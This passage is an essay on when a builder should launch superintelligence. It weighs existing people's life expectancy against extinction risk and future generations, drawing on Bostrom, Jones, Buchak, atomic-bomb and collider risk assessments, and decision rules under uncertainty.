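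The pace of safety work also matters, and a moderate pace justifies a longer wait than a very slow or very fast one. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, someone with 40 years left to live should launch at once, because waiting gains her too little. If the risk falls by 10% a year, she should wait about nine years, and if it falls by 90% a year, she should wait less than two.

Bostrom credits a simpler version of this trade-off to Binder, who in 2021 weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In that version, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch equals the background hazard rate. The trade-off becomes worrying when a builder's own prospects are worse than humanity's. Suppose a founder with ten years left is holding back because the risk is 60%. If a new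 safety technique cuts the risk to 45%, he will want to launch. The technique makes the technology safer, but it also leads him to expose everyone to a 45% risk that they didn't face while he was holding back.

### What constant death rates leave out

In the formula, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Real death rates are low for most of life and then climb steeply. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, less than a third of the rate in his model. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula puts the best launch time about 11 years away, at a risk of about 6%. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still much longer than 0.7 years.

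The difference is even larger for individuals. A healthy woman of 40 whose chance of dying this year is 0.2%, and doubles every eight years, can expect about 38 more years, close to Bostrom's average. If we apply his rule with her actual death rate at each age, she should wait about 13 years, until the risk is down to 5%. A ten-year-old on the same curve should wait about 29 years, until it is about 1%. Children already have a death rate about as low as the one superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they would gain little from speed while they are young.

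So a parent who thinks only of a young child's survival should launch at about the same time as someone who thinks only of humanity's. Here, unlike with buried waste, acting in the child's interest would protect later generations quite well. The conflict is instead between future generations and people who are old or sick, a group that even healthy 40-year-olds will eventually join.

Bostrom points out that the poor also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If policy gives extra weight to the worse off, the launch should come sooner than his main results suggest. This is a serious objection to delay, because the people who can wait most easily are young, healthy and rich.

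Death rates could also change before the launch. Weaker AI systems might help people make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous. Or doctors might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. A builder who wants more time for safety without sacrificing the old could therefore support ordinary research on ageing.

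### Impatience and late pauses

In Bostrom's basic model, people with a strong pure time preference are more cautious, though we might expect them to be reckless about the future. Most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so they give up less by waiting, but they still give nearly full weight to the danger of dying soon. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the person with 40 years left in the original example would wait 2.6 years instead of 0.7.

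This reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. If it would be twice as good, the same person, still discounting at 3%, would launch at once, because she dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. An impatient founder may therefore be more or less careful than a patient one, depending on how much he expects superintelligence to improve daily life.

Bostrom also expects safety work to proceed unevenly, with moderate progress until superintelligence is technically possible, rapid progress once researchers can study the actual system, and slower progress after the easiest problems run out. On these assumptions, he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best time to pause is after building the system and before using it widely, usually for a few months or years. In many of his scenarios, existing people would gain if builders reached that point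 sooner.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom's main argument for that burst is that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors. The advice also requires builders to stop when the product is ready and rivals are close behind. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

He also models builders who do not know the starting risk but can run tests as safety improves. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The builder should then choose a policy instead of a fixed launch date, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems, since one with an 80% risk has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five in a row. But five passes do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk,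 because a system with a 10% risk would pass all five 59% of the time and one with a 20% risk 33% of the time.

### Grandchildren and ageing parents

Bostrom briefly considers people's love for their families. An old woman who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. But young people love their parents and grandparents too, which gives them a reason to want an earlier launch. He concludes that these concerns might roughly cancel out.

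We can test this with a boy whose chance of dying this year is close to zero and his grandmother, whose chance is 6%. The risk of launching is again 20% now and 18% next year. If the launch happens now, each can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. If it happens next year, the boy can expect 1,149 and his grandmother about 1,080. Delay therefore adds 29 years to his life expectancy and takes 40 from hers, a combined loss of 11.

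Suppose each gives the other's life half the weight of their own. When we add up what both of them care about, his gain and her loss each count 1.5 times as much, so the total still favours building quickly. Bostrom is right in this sense, because equal love in both directions doesn't change the answer.

Love may not be equal in both directions. If the grandmother gives the boy a weight of 0.5 and he gives her only 0.2, his gain counts for 43.5 and her loss for 48, so the case for speed is weaker. In models of the kind Barro introduced, love runs only from parents to children. If the boy gave his grandmother no weight, her loss would count for 40 and the family would do better to wait. The number of people who love each person also matters. Bostrom notes that many friends of the very old have died and that the very young have not yet met many people, so it is unclear which group receives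 more care.

Even if love cancels out across the whole population, it may not for a single builder. The healthy 40-year-old would gain about 27 years of expected life from a year's delay. If her only close relative is her mother, who is at 6% risk, and she counts her mother's life equally with her own, the two together lose 13 years from the delay, so she has a family reason to hurry. If she also has a young son, the three of them gain 16 years, so she has a reason to wait. But a decision that affects everyone should not depend on which of a builder's relatives are alive.

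### Do existing people care whether humanity continues?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their wellbeing, with little weight on their other preferences. Häggström is alive today and cares about future generations, but the analysis leaves this preference out. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for the chance to live to the age of 1,000, would find even 1% absurd.

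Critics in the online discussion similarly argued that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, so an analysis on behalf of existing people should include those wishes. Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view, worth examining separately. He agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a study of how to minimise existential risk.

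That reply does not fully answer the objection. Scheffler's reasons of attachment, for instance, belong to people alive now, so we can count them without taking the impersonal view. Counting them can make the best wait much longer. Suppose the person with 40 years left in Bostrom's constant-rate model minds the end of humanity as much as losing 1,400 years of her own life. Her best wait then rises from 0.7 years to about 6.6. If she minds it ten times as much, her best wait is about 21 years.

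How much people really mind is harder to establish. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for today's population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts to the next generation. His critics answered that governments do plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Both observations fit a moderate concern for the future, which would be enough to lengthen the wait. The survey by Schubert and his colleagues also suggests that this concern grows when people are told what extinction would prevent.

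Another objection is that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everyone's lives for immortality. Imagine a medieval alchemist whose elixir had a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving them all 1,400 years. People with 40 years left could expect 70 years by taking it, so the go/no-go test favours the elixir. If they had taken it, we would probably not be here. Bostrom could reply that no alchemist had good grounds for a figure as high as 5%. But if an alchemist had, his contemporaries would have had the same reason to drink the elixir that we supposedly have to build the technology now.

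The go/no-go test also treats two different outcomes as equal. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gives existing people the same life expectancy as one that is certain to kill 97% of them and save the rest. Few people would defend the second launch, yet it is much better for future generations, because the 240 million survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to progress. That distinction is less helpful to a builder, because she would be launching the technology herself.

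Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, just as the patient decides in the surgery comparison. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that one can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. Häggström suspects that readers will take the paper as advice anyway, while Bostrom can claim, if challenged, that he was only exploring one moral view.

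Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see no "fundamental tension" between protecting people alive today and caring about the future. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best way to protect our loved ones and also makes a good long-term future more likely. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, after learning far more about how to do so safely.

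This follows if the risk is as high as they believe. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, even a person with ten years left should wait about six years. A person with 40 years left should wait about 15 years, and humanity about 45. So all of them should wait at first, but as the technology becomes safer, the old will want to launch sooner than is best for later generations.

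### Growth and longer lives

If superintelligence made people richer without making them live longer, the case for taking risks would be much weaker. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for economic growth. In his simple model, each year of using AI raises incomes by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached.

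The best time to stop depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones estimates that an average American values it at about six times her yearly consumption. Society should keep using AI until that figure reaches the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk, which is 10. The time this takes depends on *η* from the Ramsey formula, the measure of how fast an extra dollar loses value:

| *η* | Years of AI use | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
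|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The answer changes so much because, when *η* is 2 or more, money can improve a life only up to a limit. On Jones's numbers, an American's present life is worth 6 units a year, and with *η* at 2 even infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. She should therefore refuse any risk of extinction above one in seven, whatever the economic gain. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases.

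Future generations make no difference to these results because their number multiplies both the benefit of growth and the loss from extinction, and so cancels out. In Bostrom's timing model, by contrast, the main benefit of speed goes to present people who would otherwise die before the launch, while later generations share the danger. Caring about the future therefore favours delay only if later people would gain less from speed than people alive today would.

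Poor people may reasonably disagree with rich people about growth, since an extra dollar is worth more to the poor. The case for taking a large risk is also weaker if incomes would rise without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include this growth and to allow safety to improve during a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and in the corrected model pausing is better than not pausing in some cases.

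Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking even for people with a high *η*, who are otherwise cautious, if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. The ceiling limits how much extra income can benefit them, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. So Jones and Bostrom agree that the case for accepting a high risk rests mainly on medicine. That case doesn't apply to a product that will mostly make people richer.

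### Paying for safety

A builder can also spend more on making the technology safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that American government agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

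How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, half of which can't be removed by any amount of spending. He assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. The best share is at least 1% in most of the cases he tries, though it can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

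These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding a modest concern for them raises the amounts substantially, but the case for spending much more does not depend on it. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist case, because that case would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

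Such spending would also reduce the conflict between the living and those who come later, because faster safety work shortens the delay that future generations need. In the earlier example, the best wait was 30 years, and the risk at launch was 0.8%. If extra spending made the risk fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would be about 17.5 years, and the risk at launch would be 0.4%.

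## How should one choose when the chance of catastrophe is unknown?

Bostrom and Jones start their calculations from a figure for the risk, but under deep uncertainty a builder has no well-founded figure. Physicists faced this problem during the Second World War, when some of those working on the atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse, but they fuse only at enormous temperatures. A bomb might heat the air around it enough to start fusion. If the energy from that fusion heated the next layer of air enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

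Hot air also loses energy, mainly because its electrons radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, several physicists gave persuasive reasons why the reaction could not spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946 in report LA-602. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily when they collide. They still found that the losses always exceeded the gains, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced those.

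Bethe (1946), a leading physicist on the project, explained to the public that an atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years. He was confident that existing bombs, and probably future ones, would not start such reactions in air or water, but he wanted a fresh analysis before anyone tested an improved design.

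Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended less firmly, writing that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes this as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. But the report is dated a year after Trinity, so it is an uncertain guide to what those people knew in 1945. Teller did tell Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then extrapolated further from known facts. But he was then arguing that the much larger hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to play up the earlier risk.

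### Compton's limit

In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million, since LA-602 contains nothing from which to derive a probability. He asked Hans Bethe about it in 2000, through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did give the figure and regarded it as roughly the highest risk he could accept. Scientific American's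 *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed several times that many people on an average day. If the bomb ended the war even one day sooner, taking the risk could have saved lives in expectation, counting only people then alive. This calculation might justify the number, but it doesn't show that Compton was entitled to choose it. Most of the people at risk lived in countries that had no part in the project, and nobody had asked them or their governments.

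Kent argues that societies should agree on acceptable limits well before any particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should join the debate. Physicists can estimate how likely a reaction is, but they cannot use physics to determine how much risk other people should bear. Requiring individual consent would give each of 8 billion people a veto, so Häggström asks for the collective consent of well-informed voters instead.

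A limit on risk must also cover the total, not just each step. Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of AI, a figure he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If companies took a 2% risk with every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated it to be 90%. Bethe could compare a bomb with the stars and use a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave. For now, a Compton constant would therefore mostly express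 its author's judgement.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A proper calculation may still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster gives only its probability if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the argument's being sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

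Suppose a safety report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of disaster. The overall risk is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is only one in a thousand, and they still get an overall risk of about one in a million. Almost all the risk comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly reduce it.

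A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know lives are at stake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

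It is much harder to say how likely disaster would be if the argument failed, and the 1% above is only an assumption. The formula from Ord and colleagues matters when somebody has described a mechanism for disaster that experts can't dismiss at once, not for every imaginable danger. For example, a flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe would give us no reason to fear dropping one. Ord and colleagues explain that nobody knows a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

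The best remedy is a second argument that does not rely on the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example with a 1% chance of disaster, this lowers the overall risk to about one in 90 million.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) combined arguments in this way when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could make a dangerous black hole. They argued that any black hole it made should decay almost at once. If black holes did last, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays should already have done damage. If that argument also failed, the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes that could quickly consume the Earth. According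 to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is this low, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

### How physicists assessed collider risks

Kent examined an earlier case, the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert everything they touched into more of the same. Two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the stars, which are exposed to similar natural collisions, to calculate upper bounds on this risk.

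One group put the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation at less than 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent". They added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent replied that the bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Even for ten years, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. He doubts that anyone would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

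The other group at first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such assurances after Kent criticised them, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get new authorisation for the experiments. The bound was only an upper limit, and the true risk may have been zero. Kent did not dispute the strong theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. He showed only that the bounds by themselves were too weak to reassure the public.

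Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction to the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They allowed for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Kent derives a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it is below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people, so he argues that, for consistency, the risk of killing everyone alive should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

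It would be very hard to show that a project meets either standard. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, then even under the looser limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 10⁻¹² a year. Kent accepts that stricter limits might prevent some interesting experiments, but thinks it premature to assume that they would halt progress. His limits also don't account for a project's benefits, and he grants that this criticism is partly fair.

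### Three rules for the same gamble

Suppose a builder's technology has an 80% chance of an outcome worth +100 and a 20% chance of one worth −400. If she does not build it, things stay as they are, which counts as 0.

The expected value of building is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so someone who goes by expected value is indifferent. Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. Building could lead to −400 and not building leads to 0, so she chooses not to build.

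*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) defends a rule between these two. The builder will get at least −400, and she has an 80% chance of getting 500 more. Expected value gives the extra 500 a weight of 0.8. Under the risk-weighted rule she can give it a different weight, *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the weight is 0.64 and building is worth −400 + 0.64 × 500 = −80, so she declines to build.

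| Rule | Value of building | Build only if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 20% |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | −80 | 10.6% |
| Maximin | −400 | No chance is low enough, unless it is zero |

Buchak argues that this caution is rational. A person can know how much she values each outcome and how likely it is, and still have to decide how far a better best case makes up for a worse worst case. Buchak also thinks caution can be unreasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives too little importance to everything that would probably go well.

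Maximin is the only one of these rules that needs no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drew on Rawls to say when people should use it:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

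A builder who doesn't know the odds may still fail to meet the second condition. A wealthy founder might care little about further gains, but a patient whose disease the technology could cure cares a great deal.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that inaction can be catastrophic too, so a strong rule of precaution may forbid every option. Suppose that not building in the gamble carries a one-in-a-million chance of −401, from a plague that the technology would have stopped. Maximin then favours building, despite its 20% chance of −400. Gardiner's last condition excludes a plague that is merely invented, but a real risk of plague would still count. If both options could end in extinction, maximin can't rank them. It is useful mainly when the worst outcome of one option is acceptable.

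Those who reject maximin have to work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where the figures often come from experts' contested judgements. Doing nothing is also a choice, so a decision-maker can't avoid the problem by waiting for better figures.

### The value of waiting for a test

Waiting can still be the best choice if it brings new information. Suppose that in a year the builder could run a test that shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and that the delay reduces the value of whatever follows, good or bad, by 5%. She builds only if the technology passes, which gives her an 80% chance of 95 and a 20% chance of 0, for an expected value of 76. If the test catches only half of the dangerous cases, she also has a 10% chance of −380, and the expected value of waiting falls to 38.

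In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about whether to develop a natural area. Preserving the area leaves open the option of developing it later, but development may be impossible to reverse. An irreversible step therefore has an added disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later. This is true even for someone who maximises expected value and is not averse to risk.

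Keeping the option open also makes it less important to know the probability. With the perfect test, waiting is better than building now whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.2%. Suppose a builder knows only that the chance is between 2% and 50%. She can't tell whether building now is better than never building, but waiting for the test is better than both.

An imperfect test may not satisfy a cautious builder. If the technology passes a test that misses half of the dangerous cases, the chance of catastrophe is still about 11%. That is just above the 10.6% limit for the risk-weighted rule, so a builder who follows that rule would still decline, but one who goes by expected value would build.

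Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. When they can learn only by using the technology, a small trial that they can stop is better than a full launch or a long delay. Kent suggested that Brookhaven could have begun with cautious experiments to check the physics. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since some patients will die before testing is finished, and Bostrom's launch-date models account for such deaths. Waiting would also cease to be an option if a rival launched first.

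### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. Any sensible passenger would refuse even if travelling alone, so the case does not show whether we should be more careful with our families than with ourselves.

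A better test is a more closely balanced choice, such as Buchak's example of someone who could leave a dull, secure job for a risky start-up. On her figures, the start-up has an expected value of 4.01, against 4 for staying, but its risk-weighted value is only 3.10. A mother could reasonably make either choice for herself, but it is less clear that she may take an equally risky gamble with her baby's future.

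*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes Buchak's view that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, as with a baby, Buchak holds that we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that the child can't fairly complain that we took too much risk with her life.

Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives a ratio of three to one. A similar rule with a ratio of five to one would lower the acceptable chance of catastrophe in the builder's gamble from 10.6% to about 8%.

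Caution can favour action. If a baby is ill and the only treatment offers the same odds as the builder's gamble, then treating her is worth −80, while leaving her untreated is certain to be worth −300, so even a very cautious parent should choose the treatment.

Buchak also applies the rule to how a policy divides its benefits. If a technology gives 80% of people a gain of 100 and the other 20% a loss of 400, someone behind the veil of ignorance faces the same gamble as the builder, and under the risk-weighted rule she should reject it. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that Buchak's defence depends on a version of John Harsanyi's assumption, which Rawls rejected, that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

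The rule is difficult to apply to several people at once. Suppose we can give Ann and Bob 40 each, or toss a coin and give the winner 100. If both use *r*(*p*) = *p*², each values the coin toss at 25, so both prefer the certain 40. But the coin toss always produces a total of 100, while giving them 40 each produces 80. If we applied the rule to the total, we would toss the coin against the wishes of both. Jacob Nebel objects that Buchak's method leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences in this way.

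Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires us to assess each person's prospects before combining them. This works for people who will exist whatever we do. But someone who will be born only if the technology succeeds has no level of welfare if it fails, so we can't work out her risk-weighted prospects. Respect for people's attitudes to risk is therefore a reason for extra care with living people, including children, but we can't use it to decide how cautious a builder should be about whether future generations exist.

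### Can caution favour extinction?

Buchak applies her principle to future generations. Since we don't know their attitudes to risk, she thinks decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew warns that this kind of caution can have a repugnant result, because the survival of humanity is also a gamble. Suppose that survival has an 85% chance of leading to a good future worth +100 and a 15% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −400, and that extinction counts as 0. The expected value of survival is +25, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*² its risk-weighted value is about −39, so a cautious person who wants the greatest total welfare should prefer extinction. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew shows that apparently reasonable figures can lead such a person to support efforts towards voluntary extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust arguments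 that combine a theory of value with a decision rule and accept whatever follows.

Under the same rule, the builder should not risk −400. This caution protects humanity if that outcome is extinction, but if some outcomes are worse than extinction, it may mean choosing extinction to avoid them. Someone who shares Scheffler's attachment to the chain of generations would not count its end as 0, which makes Pettigrew's conclusion harder to reach.

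### Cluelessness about distant effects

So far we have assumed that the builder knows which outcomes her choice could lead to, but the effects of any act continue for centuries. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a few wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that we can usually ignore unforeseeable effects. We have no more reason to think that crossing the street will cause a war than that waiting on the kerb will, so the possibilities cancel out. She is more troubled by cases where we have reasons on both sides but no good way to weigh them. A charity that saves children's lives also changes the size of the population, which could affect later generations in many good and bad ways. Similarly, a researcher who makes AI systems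 more reliable may prevent accidents but also encourage companies to deploy them sooner.

When the chance of catastrophe is unknown, a person may be able to give only a range of probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe in the builder's gamble is between 5% and 40%, the expected value of building ranges from +75 to −100. Picking one figure within the range of probabilities would be arbitrary, but without one, the builder cannot use expected value to decide whether to build.

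This is a serious difficulty for longtermists, who hold that people can predictably improve the far future. Caring more about later generations does not help, because it raises the stakes on both sides without showing which is more likely. The difficulty is less serious for a builder who can wait for the perfect test, since waiting is best at every probability in her range. But she would face it again if the delay had large effects that she couldn't foresee.

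### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected value also becomes hard to trust when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if we count the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's estimates. Häggström notes that, on Bostrom's largest estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe amounts to trillions of expected deaths, and that taking this literally would make even crossing a street hard to justify.

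Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If you choose by expected value, he can persuade you by promising a larger reward, unless your trust in him falls as fast as the promised reward grows.

A rule of ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, would let a builder take a 1% risk by dividing her project into 20,000 steps that each carry a risk of about one in 2 million. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) show that we must sometimes give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a much larger one, sometimes turn down enormous gains to avoid a minute increase in risk, or have inconsistent preferences, in which we prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

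The risk-weighted rule reduces the weight of unlikely benefits and increases the weight of unlikely losses. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance of a vast benefit gets a weight of one in a trillion, while the same chance of a vast loss gets about two in a million. This strengthens the case for avoiding remote disasters and weakens the case for speculative schemes to create a wonderful future, though a large enough possible benefit would still justify them.

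*Big Bang, Low Bar* holds that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Since this rule alone could justify banning almost everything, the paper recommends also considering how credible the people raising the concern are. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost knew their subject, while the mugger in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging offers no evidence. The paper adds that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities of disaster people cite are far from tiny.

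### When descendants change the verdict

The builder's original gamble can stand for the gains and losses of people alive now. Adding later generations changes the verdict under some rules but not others, depending on what they have at stake:

| What later generations add | Expected value | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0: indifferent | −80: decline | Decline |
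| A further loss of 100 if it fails | −20: decline | −116: decline | Decline |
| The same again, both gain and loss | 0: indifferent | −160: decline | Decline |
| A further gain of 150 if it works | +120: build | +16: build | Decline |
| A 10% chance of −1,000 unless she builds | 0 against −100: build | −80 against −190: build | Build |

If failure means extinction and success mainly helps people alive now, considering descendants would lead an otherwise indifferent builder to decline. It makes no difference to a more cautious builder, who would have declined anyway. If descendants share the gains and losses in the same proportion as the living, considering them doesn't change the decision, as with economic growth in Jones's model. Considering them favours building if they would inherit a cure whose dangers fall only on its first users, or if the technology would protect them from something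 worse. In the latter case, even someone who follows maximin should build.

Concern for descendants also makes smaller risks worth testing for. If including their losses raises the total loss from failure from 400 to 4,000, waiting a year for the perfect test is better than building at once when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.12%, instead of 1.2%.

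## What restraint do high personal stakes call for?

A woman who believes that a new technology could kill her child may want to do more than wait for it to be tested. If she runs a company developing it, she may decide to build it before someone worse does. If she opposes it, she may start to think that sabotage or violence is justified. Love and fear can lead to either conclusion, so their strength is little evidence that either is right.

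### Racing to get there first

The builder may reason like this:

1. My son may die if somebody builds this technology carelessly.
2. Others will build it soon whether or not I do.
3. I would build it more safely than they would.
4. So my son is safer if I try to build it first.

This overlooks how rivals will react to her. Suppose a rival working alone would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and she would run 10%. If her arrival makes both of them hurry, and hurrying raises each risk by half, the risks become 30% and 15%. If she has an even chance of winning, her entry raises the danger to her son from 20% to 22.5%. She would need a better than two-in-three chance of winning to make him safer.

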